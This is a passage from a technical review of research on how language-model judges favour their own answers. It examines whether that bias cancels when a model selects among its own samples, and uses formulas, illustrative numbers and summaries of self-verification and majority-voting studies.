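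On average, the judges favoured their own right answers by about 10.5 percentage points and their own wrong answers by about 17.6. The difference was 7.09 points, with a 95% interval from 2.21 to 11.97. Jin and colleagues conclude that a general preference for one's own output can't fully explain why the judges accept their own errors.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than that for own-error acceptance. Gemma accounts for much of the average, and without it the mean difference would be about 3.3 points. Percentage points can also mislead here, because a judge that already accepts most right answers has little room to favour its own, which makes the preference look smaller on right answers. Odds ratios allow for this, and on that scale only Gemma and Lingshu had a stronger preference for their own wrong answers than for their own right ones. None of the six differences was statistically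 significant after correction for multiple tests.

A judge's preference for its own right answers needn't be favouritism either. It has already solved those questions once, so it can often confirm its answers by solving them again. Other models' right answers include some to questions that the judge gets wrong, so it is less likely to confirm them. Checking answers this way would therefore lead the judge to prefer its own answers, both right and wrong, as the study found.

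### Solving again with the answer hidden

Jin and colleagues also tested directly whether models repeat their errors. If a judge accepts a wrong answer only because it was influenced by seeing that answer in the prompt, hiding the answer should help. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and had it answer them again in a new conversation that didn't include the first answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it.

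A stricter analysis in the appendix covers 1,503 such cases. The model reached the right answer in 8.3% of them, repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it in 75.7%, and gave a different or unclear answer in 16.0%. A fresh attempt by these models therefore seldom produced an answer that could expose the mistake.

A judge that used only this method would accept more errors than an ordinary judge. Jin and colleagues tested a version that solved each question with the answer hidden and then compared the two answers. It accepted 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, while ordinary judges accepted 68% to 76%. Like Gemma in the trivia experiment, the ordinary judges caught some errors that they would have repeated if they had solved the question again. But they also rejected more right answers, so they were only slightly better at telling right from wrong.

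False acceptance did more damage when each model used its judgment of its own answer to revise that answer. Over five rounds of judging and revising, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, between 67% and 96% of initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but judged correct.

Jin and colleagues say their results don't identify why a model accepts its own errors. Repeated errors are probably part of the cause, but the answers also differed in style, which might have affected a judge's decisions too.

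### When a program decides whether a correction is right

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) found no such effect in a different task. They used instructions that a program can check, such as writing everything in capitals or including a certain word. A model wrote a draft that broke one of these instructions, and the researchers prepared an edit that the program confirmed as a good fix. The model then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from another developer also accepted or rejected the edit, but in a new conversation. The researchers told neither model that a program had checked the edit.

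The main experiment covered 85 drafts by four models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. The models rejected good fixes to their own drafts 15.3% of the time, and fresh models rejected the same fixes 20.4% of the time. The gap was −5.1 percentage points (95% interval −12.9 to 2.7), where a positive gap would have meant that models defended their own drafts. When a model rejected a fix to its own draft, it nearly always gave a specific objection, such as that the edit spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. The model simply preferred its original in only one of 39 rejections.

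The comparison with fresh models has a weakness that the medical audit avoided. All four kinds of author model rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of the fixes, but the fresh models' rejection rates ranged from 8.8% for GPT-4o-mini's drafts to 43.6% for Llama's. The gap between authors and fresh models therefore depends mostly on which fresh models happened to be strict. If the fresh models were generally stricter than the authors, the comparison could have hidden a tendency of authors to favor their own drafts.

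The result is also compatible with own-error acceptance. A model doesn't have to solve a hard problem to see that a text contains lower-case letters, and in this experiment the edit showed what needed changing, whereas the medical judges had to find the mistake themselves. If own-error acceptance comes from repeating the same faulty reasoning, it should be weak when the task needs little reasoning. The experiment also measured whether models reject good corrections, rather than whether they accept wrong answers.

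### The same wrong answer from another model

In the medical audit, a judge's own errors differed from other models' errors both in who had written them and in what they claimed. Researchers could separate these differences by taking questions on which the judge and another model reached the same wrong answer, and testing whether the judge accepts its own version more often. In the fence example, a judge that favours its own text would accept its own "12" more often than the other model's, while a judge that only solves the problem again would accept both equally often.

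The main comparison by Roytburg and colleagues doesn't rule out that a judge prefers its own wrong answer simply because it agrees with that answer. The comparison requires only that the other model's answer is also wrong.

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng used multiple-choice questions about long texts, for which each model had chosen an option and explained its choice. They then paired the judge's wrong option with the other model's reasoning, and the other model's right option with reasoning by the judge. The three stronger judges (two Llama 4 models and DeepSeek-V3) became more likely to switch to the right option when the explanation for it was their own. The two weaker judges tended to stay with their original wrong option.

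The stronger judges, then, sometimes gave their own writing more weight than their earlier belief. But a strong model assigned to defend the right option may also write a better argument than its opponent, so the judges may have responded to quality. In a further test, the judge reworded the other model's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style. This made judges more likely to choose their own wrong answers, perhaps because the main difference left was whether the judge agreed with the answer.

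Other experiments keep the error identical and change where it appears in the conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Fourteen open non-reasoning models recovered from the mistake far less often when it was in their own reply, with an average relative reduction of 64.5%. Reasoning models showed little or no reduction. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated the same code as more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn, but not when the prompt merely stated that they had written it.

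The models in Tsui's main experiment hadn't made the mistakes themselves, so the result concerns where a text appears in the conversation, not who wrote it. A judge that sees every candidate in a new prompt should avoid this effect. Tsui also took errors that models had actually made and failed to correct, and showed them to the models as if they came from the user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing the apparent source made no difference for most of these errors, as expected if the model believed the answer or didn't know enough to correct it.

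## Does the bias cancel when every candidate is the model's own?

There is a simple argument that self-preference can't affect within-model selection:

1. The model wrote every candidate, so every candidate is equally its own.
2. A judge that favours its own text therefore adds the same amount to every candidate's score.
3. Choosing the best candidate depends only on the differences between scores.
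4. Adding the same amount to every score leaves those differences unchanged, so the bias has no effect.

A fixed bonus for authorship cancels when it raises every candidate's score equally and the system compares the scores only with each other. A preference for typical answers doesn't cancel, because it raises some candidates' scores more than others. Even an authorship bonus can fail to cancel, since some candidates may look more like the model's own work than others, and some systems compare each score with a fixed threshold instead of with the other scores.

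### Which parts of a score survive subtraction

Write the score that a judge gives candidate i as

score(i) = q(i) + b · own(i) + λ · t(i) + noise(i)

Here q is the candidate's quality, and own is 1 if the judge's model wrote the candidate and 0 otherwise. The bonus for own text is b, which corresponds to γ in the regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues. The candidate's typicality is t, and λ is the weight the judge gives it (not the family term written with the same letter in that regression). The noise is the part of the score that changes when the judge scores the same candidate again.

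If the judge's model wrote both A and B, then own is 1 for both, and

score(A) − score(B) = [q(A) − q(B)] + λ · [t(A) − t(B)] + [noise(A) − noise(B)]

The bonus b cancels, whatever its size or sign. It seems to be negative for nine of the twenty judges Yang and colleagues tested. It can also vary between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a self-preference of −40 points on text generation and −26 on explanations. This variation doesn't matter here, because all the candidates answer the same prompt. The typicality term remains unless the candidates are equally typical. The noise also remains, but repeating the comparison can average it out.

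The result also holds for a judge that chooses randomly but favors higher scores. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) describes the standard logit model, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its score. Two sets of scores give the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by a constant. When every candidate is the judge's own, b is added to every score, so the judge's choices don't depend on b and b can't be estimated from them.

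Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, applied a very similar formula to human ratings, with true usefulness in place of q and the text's log-probability under a base model (one without chat training) in place of t. Among 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct, the more probable answer tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. The estimated weight on log-probability was 0.57 under one base model and 0.65 under another. This implies that raters tend to prefer the more typical of two equally useful answers. The weights come from human ratings, but a model trained on such ratings could learn the same preference.

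That study does not estimate λ for a judge choosing among its own samples. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that most judges overrate low-perplexity text, which suggests that λ is often positive, but this finding comes from comparing answers by different models.

### A wrong answer that wins whatever the bonus

The following numbers are invented. Candidate A is correct, with a quality of 1.0 and a typicality of 0.2. Candidate B is wrong but otherwise well argued, with a quality of 0.4 and a typicality of 0.9. With λ = 1 and no noise, the scores are

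A: 1.0 + b + 0.2 = 1.2 + b
B: 0.4 + b + 0.9 = 1.3 + b

The judge picks B for every value of b. B's quality is 0.6 lower than A's, but it gets 0.7 more for typicality. The judge would pick A if λ were below 0.86 (0.6/0.7).

Now suppose that the judge doesn't compare the candidates but accepts any answer that scores at least 1.4.

| Bonus b | Score of A (right) | Score of B (wrong) | Choice by ranking | Answers that pass the threshold |
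|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.30 | B | Neither |
| 0.15 | 1.35 | 1.45 | B | B only |
| 0.3 | 1.50 | 1.60 | B | Both |

Without the bonus, neither answer passes. With a bonus of 0.15, only the wrong answer passes. With a bonus of 0.3, both pass, so the system keeps whichever it draws first, usually B, because a model produces its typical answers more often.

In general, a worse but more typical candidate wins a comparison whenever the difference in quality is smaller than λ times the difference in typicality. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove the equivalent result for any fixed feature of an answer that a judge rewards, and show that further comparisons don't correct the error. To measure the error, they built sets of 30 answers, five of them fully correct, from true and false statements, and padded some answers with authoritative-sounding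 clauses that added no content. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, ranking answers by their wins recovered on average only half of the five best, and more comparisons didn't help. The experiment confirms how the error arises but doesn't give a value for λ, because the feature it tested was elaboration and the judge hadn't written the answers.

Their paper also shows that a judge's comparisons can't determine how much of a score comes from quality and how much from the feature. Setting λ to 1 predicts the same verdicts as setting λ to 0 and raising each candidate's quality by exactly its typicality. Xu and colleagues checked the equivalent claim for elaboration on 48 sets of real verdicts, and every value of the weight fitted equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. A developer who sees a judge prefer B therefore needs outside information, such as an answer key, to tell whether it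 prefers B's content or B's typicality.

### Why measured self-preference is a poor guide

When researchers compare a judge's own answers with outside answers of equal quality, both b and λ contribute to the result. If t stands for how probable each text is for the judge's model, then

measured self-preference = b + λ · (average t of own answers − average t of outside answers)

Two judges might both overrate their own answers by 0.3 points for different reasons. The first adds a bonus of 0.3 to its own answers and has no preference for typical text. The second adds no bonus but has a λ of 1, and its own answers are 0.3 more typical than other models' answers. When each judge ranks only its own candidates, the first is unbiased, but the second still favours typical answers. A published self-preference figure doesn't distinguish between these two judges.

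Studies that control for familiarity come closer to separating b from λ. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for it, the advantage for a judge's own family shrank by 61%. If familiarity caused that part of the effect, this would suggest a large role for λ. The remaining 39% would then belong mostly to b and would cancel in a ranking.

### Candidates that look more or less like the model's own

A judge without authorship information can only estimate whether it wrote an answer. Then own(i) is something like the judge's estimated probability that it wrote candidate i, rather than exactly 1 for every candidate, and the difference between two scores includes b · [own(A) − own(B)].

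With λ = 0.8 and the same two candidates, the correct answer, A, now wins by 1.16 to 1.12. But if b is 0.3 and the judge assigns a 50% probability to having written A and 90% to having written B, it adds 0.15 to A's score and 0.27 to B's, and the wrong answer wins by 1.39 to 1.31. If these probabilities simply increase with typicality, the effect is the same as that of a larger λ.

A result from Panickssery and colleagues offers some evidence that a judge recognises some of its own text more confidently than the rest, and that its preference tends to vary with that recognition. For each pair of summaries, they recorded how confidently a model recognised its own summary and how confidently it preferred it. The rank correlation between the two (Kendall's τ, where 0 means none and 1 means identical order) was 0.41 and 0.37 for GPT-3.5 on the two news datasets before any extra training, and 0.73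 and 0.50 for Llama 2.

This doesn't show that one of a model's answers to a prompt can look more like its own than another does. Each model wrote only one summary per article, at temperature zero, and the competing summary always came from another source. A clumsy competing summary would make a model more confident on both questions.

### A larger bonus for wrong answers

The bonus would also not cancel if it were larger for a judge's own wrong answers than for its own correct ones. In the example, A leads B by 0.6 when the judge has no preference for typicality, so the bonus for the wrong answer would have to exceed the bonus for the correct one by more than 0.6 to reverse the choice. If A's lead were small, a small difference in bonus would be enough.

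Jin and colleagues found that judges' preference for their own answers was, on average, 7.09 points stronger on wrong answers. But a constant bonus alone can produce such a gap, because judges already accept right answers more often. In a logistic model, a bonus of 1 raises an acceptance rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 90% only to 96%. The finding therefore doesn't refute the premise that right and wrong answers get an equal bonus, though the premise remains uncertain.

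A maximum score can also keep the bias from cancelling. Suppose an unbiased judge would give a right answer 9 out of 10 and a wrong one 8. If self-preference adds 2 points to each, both get 10, and the choice between them then depends on position, chance or a further round of comparisons.

### Thresholds, abstention and early stopping

If a judge accepts or rejects each answer by comparing its score with a threshold, adding b to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold by b. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes such a judge by the share of right answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it accepts. A positive b raises both shares.

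To see the cost, take a model that is right 60% of the time and a judge whose scores have normally distributed noise. These figures are again invented:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 68% | 21% | 83% | 2.0 |
| Bonus of 0.8 standard deviations | 90% | 50% | 73% | 1.4 |

The bonus lowers accuracy by ten points and reduces the number of attempts by about a third. A negative bonus would make the judge reject more answers and make the accepted ones more reliable. In this model, a developer can undo a constant bonus by raising the threshold, if they set it using the language model's own answers and know which of those are right. A threshold based on other language models' answers would be too low by b.

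General leniency has the same effect as self-preference under this rule, and it also cancels in a ranking. In the medical audit by Jin and colleagues, false acceptance was more common than false rejection in 27 of 30 model-dataset pairs, a pattern that general leniency alone could produce.

A system that can abstain might rank its candidates, give the highest-scoring one only if it scores at least 1.4, and otherwise tell the user that it doesn't know. In the example, B ranks first whatever the bonus b is, but the bonus affects whether the user sees B. With no bonus the system abstains, and with a bonus of 0.3 it gives the user B, which is wrong.

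Loops that stop as soon as an answer passes have the same weakness, since one false acceptance ends the search. When Jin and colleagues had models judge and revise their answers over five rounds, the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset. A system could instead stop when the best candidate's score leads the next one's by a certain margin, since the bonus cancels in the difference between the two scores.

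### Pools that include outside text

Some systems add a human draft or another model's answer to the pool, so the bonus applies to only some of the candidates. Suppose candidate C comes from another model and is correct, with a quality of 1.3 and a typicality of 0.1. Its score of 1.4 beats B's 1.3 without a bonus, but a bonus of 0.3 raises B's score to 1.6, and B wins.

How much this matters depends on the judge and the source of the outside text. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), language models choosing between résumés generally favoured their own text less over other models' text than over people's. DeepSeek-V3 was 69% more likely to select its own résumés than those by Llama 3.3 70B, and 28% more likely to select its own than those by GPT-4o. After an adjustment for quality, its biases were 15.5% and 12%, while GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's résumés over its own. With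 human annotations as the measure of quality, neither model's bias was statistically significant.

That difference fits the shared preference for model-written text that Żatuchin found. If a judge gives the same bonus to all model-written text, the bonus cancels when every candidate comes from a model, even if the models differ, but it puts a human draft at a disadvantage.

Position bias can distort these measurements too. In Żatuchin's reanalysis, the order of the options determined 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices involving its own product descriptions, compared with 26% for descriptions by other models. This made Llama appear to disfavour its own text by 19.5 percentage points, but it favoured its own text by 1.9 points among the choices that didn't change with the order.

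### When favouring typical answers helps

A defender of within-model selection could accept that λ doesn't cancel but argue that it isn't a problem. Majority voting works because a model's most common answer is often correct. Typicality is therefore evidence of quality, and a judge that can't fully check an answer should give typicality some weight. That weight would be a bias only if it were greater than the evidence warrants.

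Whether the weight helps depends on the question. The fence in the earlier example needs 13 posts, but cutting a 60-metre rope into 5-metre pieces gives 12 pieces. If a model answers both questions with "12" 60% of the time and "13" 30% of the time, its most common answer is right for the rope and wrong for the fence.

The judge sees one candidate of each kind. Let typicality be the frequency of the final answer, and let the right answer have a quality advantage of 0.3. With logistic noise of scale 0.3, the chance of choosing the right answer is

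P(right) = σ( (0.3 + λ · [t(right) − t(wrong)]) / 0.3 )

| Weight λ | Rope (commonest answer right) | Fence (commonest answer wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% |

A weight of 1 raises accuracy by 15 points on the rope question and lowers it by 23 on the fence question, so it raises overall accuracy only if more than 61% of the questions are like the rope one. This threshold is higher for better judges, because they have less need for typicality as a guide. It is 50% for a judge that can't tell right from wrong at all and 68% for one that sees a quality advantage of 0.6.

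The pool itself already favours common answers. If six of ten candidates end in "12", a judge that picks blindly will choose "12" 60% of the time with no preference for typicality. In a large pool, under the logit model, the chance of selecting an answer is proportional to its sampling probability times the exponential of its score. If t is the log-probability of the answer, this becomes

P(selected) ∝ p^(1 + λ) · exp(q)

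With λ = 1 and answers of equal quality, a model that generates three answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time selects them 78%, 20% and 2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues derive a similar sharpening for models trained on human preferences.

Majority voting is the extreme case because it chooses by frequency alone, so experiments on voting show how well frequency predicts correctness. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found that additional votes raise accuracy on easy questions and lower it on hard ones, and that on a mixed set accuracy can first rise and then fall. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and each sample has an 85% chance of being right on the easy 60% of questions and a 40% chance on the hard 40%. Accuracy is 67% with one sample, 71% with a vote over five, and 60% with a vote over very many, because the vote then gets every hard question wrong.

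In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, using two small models from 2024 and 64 samples per question. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. But average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the losses were mostly smaller than the gains. For example, a question that a model gets right 5% of the time can lose only 5 points, while one it gets right 40% of the time can gain 60 points if no other answer is as common.

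Strong agreement among answers doesn't reliably show that the most common answer is right. Repeated answers may agree because the model reliably solves a problem or because it reliably makes the same mistake, as *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) points out. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers comes from a fixed preference on each question. They estimated that preference from some runs and used it to simulate independent answers for another run. For five open models, the simulation reproduced practically all the agreement. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. Agreement still predicted correctness to some extent, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

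Xu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tried to remove a judge's preference for elaborate answers. Removing it helped when elaboration was nearly unrelated to quality and hurt when the two were strongly correlated. The correlation at which the effect reversed ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the setup. If typicality behaves the same way, removing λ would help on questions with an attractive wrong answer and hurt on questions the model usually gets right.

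All this evidence for typicality concerns how often a final answer occurs, but a judge may respond instead to how probable the wording is. In Bahuguna's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's average uncertainty over a whole solution, typically about 600 tokens, barely changed when the answer token was left out, so the average mostly measured fluency.

Even the probability of the answer token was little help. In samples that disagreed with the majority, the chosen letter was still typically at least 700 million times as probable as the next option. Across questions, high confidence was 5.9 percentage points more common in correct samples. Among samples for the same question, Bahuguna found no such difference (−1.4 points, interval −5.0 to 2.2). A judge choosing among candidates for one question could therefore favour fluent or confident answers without the benefit a majority vote gets from counting answers.

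## Experiments in which a model selects among its own samples

Most experiments on within-model selection measure how often the judge's chosen answer is right, and compare that with a random pick from the same candidates, a majority vote or another judge's choice. They don't estimate how much weight the judge gives to typicality. A judge that prefers its model's usual errors should do little better than a random pick, but so should one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

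### Choosing compared with picking at random

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested whether models are better at choosing among their own answers than at writing them. Fourteen models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, wrote several answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. Each model then saw all its answers to a question in one prompt, along with a few worked examples, and named the best one by number. The generation score is the score of an answer drawn at random, and the selection score is the score of the answer the model chose. Both scores come from the same set of answers, so the difference between them measures only the value of choosing.

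The tasks were GSM8K, TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and MT-Bench (general instructions, with answers scored by GPT-4). The table gives some results, with the random pick first and the model's choice second.

| Model | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2 → 8.6 | 37.1 → 20.2 | 30.5 → 25.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 44.0 → 46.2 | 53.2 → 56.4 | 28.9 → 29.4 |
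| Llama 2 70B Chat | 42.5 → 36.6 | 47.8 → 46.2 | 48.6 → 49.5 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.2 → 92.8 | 64.2 → 65.3 | 56.2 → 55.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.3 → 76.4 | 67.1 → 69.2 | 65.7 → 66.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 → 94.3 | 79.9 → 80.1 | 77.4 → 79.1 |

Gains were statistically significant only for Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both on TriviaQA. The strongest models gained on nearly every task, but never by more than about two points. For the Llama 2 chat models, adding more worked examples or written reasoning to the prompt made little difference.

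Choosing may still have value even where the results weren't significant. Strong models had little room to improve on GSM8K, where a random pick was already right more than 90% of the time. The scoring also put choosing at a slight disadvantage, because a model that failed to name a valid candidate received the score of its worst candidate, though this usually happened in fewer than 5% of cases.

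In a further test, Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong candidates with ones that were easier to reject. For TriviaQA they used correct answers to other questions, and for GSM8K they multiplied or divided the wrong numbers by 100. The models chose better, and on TriviaQA they beat a random pick by a large margin. They could therefore do the selection task but had trouble rejecting their own plausible mistakes. This difficulty could reflect a preference for typical errors, but any judge would easily reject the answer to a different question.

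A judge can also rate answers well in general and still choose poorly among candidates for one prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four candidates, where the best has a quality of 0.90. If the judge gives all four the top mark, the choice is random and the expected quality is 0.74. The judge's scores may still correlate well with quality across a whole dataset, because it can tell easy prompts from hard ones.

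### Choosing the most consistent answer

Chen and colleagues found a much larger gain in the universal self-consistency experiments, even with one of the same models on the same benchmark. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved by 9.3 points on GSM8K, from 68.5% with a random pick to 77.8%, compared with 1.1 points in the study by Jiang and colleagues. The higher temperature of 1.0 probably explains part of the difference, since it made the random pick worse and the answers more varied.

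The instruction to follow the "majority consensus" let the model succeed by counting answers without checking any of them. A majority vote scored 78.5%, slightly more than the model's own choice. PaLM 2-L's choices agreed with the vote more often than they were correct.

The researchers also calculated what a perfect judge would have scored on the same eight candidates. For PaLM 2-L, the results were:

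| | Random pick | Model's choice | Majority vote | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 96.2 |
| MATH | 28.0 | 37.4 | 37.9 | 57.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 62.9 | 67.7 | Not possible | 93.8 |

The model achieved 55% of the possible gain on GSM8K, 32% on MATH and 16% on TruthfulQA. Consensus may help least on TruthfulQA because the most common answer can be the misconception that the question tests for.

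*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes one set of repeated attempts in which the right answer was the most common one on 45% of the problems. A majority vote over very many samples could therefore solve at most 45% of them. The right answer made up more than half of the attempts on only 20% of the problems. On another 25%, it was the most common answer only because the wrong attempts were spread over many different answers.

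The choice of criterion also affects the result. When Chen and colleagues asked PaLM 2-L to choose the most detailed summary of a government report instead of the most consistent one, ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with an expert's summary, rose from 40.2 to 42.4. A random pick scored 38.5. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a model that saw ten candidate answers, some of them artificial, tended to follow the majority. Self-reflection weakened this tendency but lowered accuracy when most candidates were right.

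### Checking every candidate

Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro verify its own solutions instead of choosing the most common answer. The model rewrote each of its 200 solutions as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looked for errors, and judged whether the final answer was correct. The table shows how many problems each method solved.

| | AIME 2024 (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
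|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Majority vote over 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Self-checking, scores only | 7 | 457 | 125 | 94 |
| Self-checking with tie-breaks | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

Self-checking beat voting on all four problem sets when the model also compared its top candidates directly. On reasoning puzzles it solved 22 more problems than voting did, a difference that is hard to attribute to luck. The AIME result is less certain because it comes from a single run on 15 problems. Without the direct comparisons, self-checking did slightly worse than voting on MATH. The three highest-scoring candidates there had an average score of nearly 90%, too close to the maximum for the scores to separate them, and direct comparison solved this problem.

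On questions with at least one right candidate, accuracy generally rose as the pool of candidates grew, even though the judge had more wrong answers to reject. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer with a clear and rigorous solution, which is easier to verify. Such solutions would have helped less if the judge had strongly preferred typical errors.

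The researchers list a score for every final answer to the AIME problem discussed earlier, which allows a closer look at typicality. The 200 solutions contained 14 different wrong answers. The five that appeared at least ten times scored between 0.36 and 0.76, while the eight that appeared once or twice all scored 0.22 or less. A preference for common errors could explain this difference, but so could the way the scores were reported. Each score seems to be the highest among all solutions with that answer, so common answers had many more chances of a high score. The rare wrong answers may also have come from cruder mistakes. The most common answer scored lower than four less common wrong ones, which would be unexpected if the model strongly preferred typical answers.

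### How verifier gain depends on errors and accuracy

When the judge accepts or rejects answers, its value depends on two error rates and on the accuracy of the model that wrote the answers (the solver). Let a be the solver's accuracy, T the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and F its false acceptance rate. The judge then accepts a·T right answers and (1 − a)·F wrong ones for every answer written, which gives

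precision = a·T / ( a·T + (1 − a)·F )

verifier gain = precision − a = a(1 − a)(T − F) / ( a·T + (1 − a)·F )

Suppose again that a solver is right 60% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of right answers. If F is 0.3, the judge accepts 0.54 right and 0.12 wrong answers per attempt, so its precision is 0.82 and the gain is 0.22. If F is 0.6, it accepts 0.24 wrong answers per attempt, so its precision falls to 0.69 and the gain to 0.09. The gain is positive whenever the judge accepts right answers more readily than wrong ones.

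How much the same judge helps depends on the solver's accuracy, and a very accurate solver gains little because it makes few errors. With T at 0.9 and F at 0.3, the gain is 26 points for a solver that is right 30% of the time, 22 points at 60%, and 6 points at 90%.

Lu and colleagues tested the measure on all 144 solver-judge pairings of 12 models. The calculated gain predicted the actual improvement from their accept-or-reject loop, and the prediction was better with ten attempts than with three.

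### Thirty-seven models checking themselves and each other

The full study covered 37 open models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Sixteen were base models, which lack the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. Lu and colleagues treated base and post-trained versions as separate families, for a total of seven.

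The nine benchmarks included GSM8K, AIME problems from 1983 to 2025, tests of graduate-level science and common sense, and two parts of MMLU. The researchers generated the other three: Sudoku, matrix multiplication and 3SAT, in which the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. They prompted the judge to act as a teacher, reason step by step about "a student's answer", and then call the answer correct or incorrect. The prompt didn't identify the model that had written the answer.

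The researchers averaged the results over three settings: a model judging its own answers (self-verification), answers by other models in its family (same-family verification), and answers by models in other families (cross-family verification).

Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when a model from another family checked them. Models that solved the problems more accurately were better judges overall, but they gained no more from checking themselves than less accurate models did. They also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained somewhat from checking themselves, whereas Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing.

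Reasoning training made the contrast stronger. It raised average problem-solving accuracy by 35.4 points for the Qwen3 models and by 8.2 points for the Qwen2.5 models. In both families, the trained models rejected fewer of their own right answers than the base models did but accepted more of their own wrong ones. The gain from self-verification fell in both families, while the gain from judging other families' answers rose.

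Training models to check solutions can have a different effect from this training, which taught them to solve problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), explicit training in verification made even small models much better at verifying their own solutions. It also made them better at judging another model's solutions.

Gains were also larger on mathematical and logical tasks than on factual questions. A completed Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to produce, while checking a factual answer usually requires the same knowledge as answering the question.

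### Similar solutions and false acceptance

To test whether judges favour answers like their own, Lu and colleagues converted the solutions into numerical representations and measured the average similarity between models' solutions for 24 pairs of models from the same family and 108 pairs from different families. In both groups, judges accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. The gain from verification clearly fell as similarity rose for pairs from different families, but the relationship was weak for pairs from the same family. This analysis left out self-verification, because each model has only one pairing with itself.

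The correlation between similarity and false acceptance could have another cause. Strong models may write similar solutions, and their mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot than a weak model's. If so, false acceptance would rise with similarity even if the judge didn't prefer familiar reasoning.

A second measure partly addresses this problem. Lu and colleagues took the probability each judge assigned to each solver's text and subtracted that solver's average across all judges, which removes most of the difference between predictable and unpredictable solvers. Judges still accepted more of a solver's wrong answers as this relative probability rose, with a slope of 0.46 across families and 0.24 within them. Verifier gain fell across families (−0.18) but rose very slightly within them (+0.04). Differences between judges remain in this comparison, so it doesn't establish that familiar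 text caused the extra acceptances.

### Why self-checking might gain little without favouritism

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models show weak self-verification because these models already check their work while solving. The researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. The search is crude, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything, but the difference is very large.

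Earlier checking could also explain the higher false acceptance rate. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and as a judge it accepts all its right answers and 20 of its 40 wrong ones. Its false acceptance rate is 50%, its precision is 75%, and the gain is 15 points. Now suppose the model runs the same check while solving and corrects the 20 errors it catches. Its accuracy rises to 80%, and the check would accept all 20 remaining wrong answers if run again, because those are the ones it missed the first time. The false acceptance rate is then 100% and the gain is zero, although the judge is no more biased than before.

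A judge from another model family may miss different errors, so it can still be useful. Lu and colleagues' results fit this account, but they also fit a real preference for familiar reasoning.

The three settings also use different solvers. When a strong model judges itself, all the answers come from a strong model, but its cross-family average includes answers by much weaker models. As the formula shows, an accurate solver leaves less to gain. Its mistakes may also be harder to catch. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all identified errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than errors by the other two.

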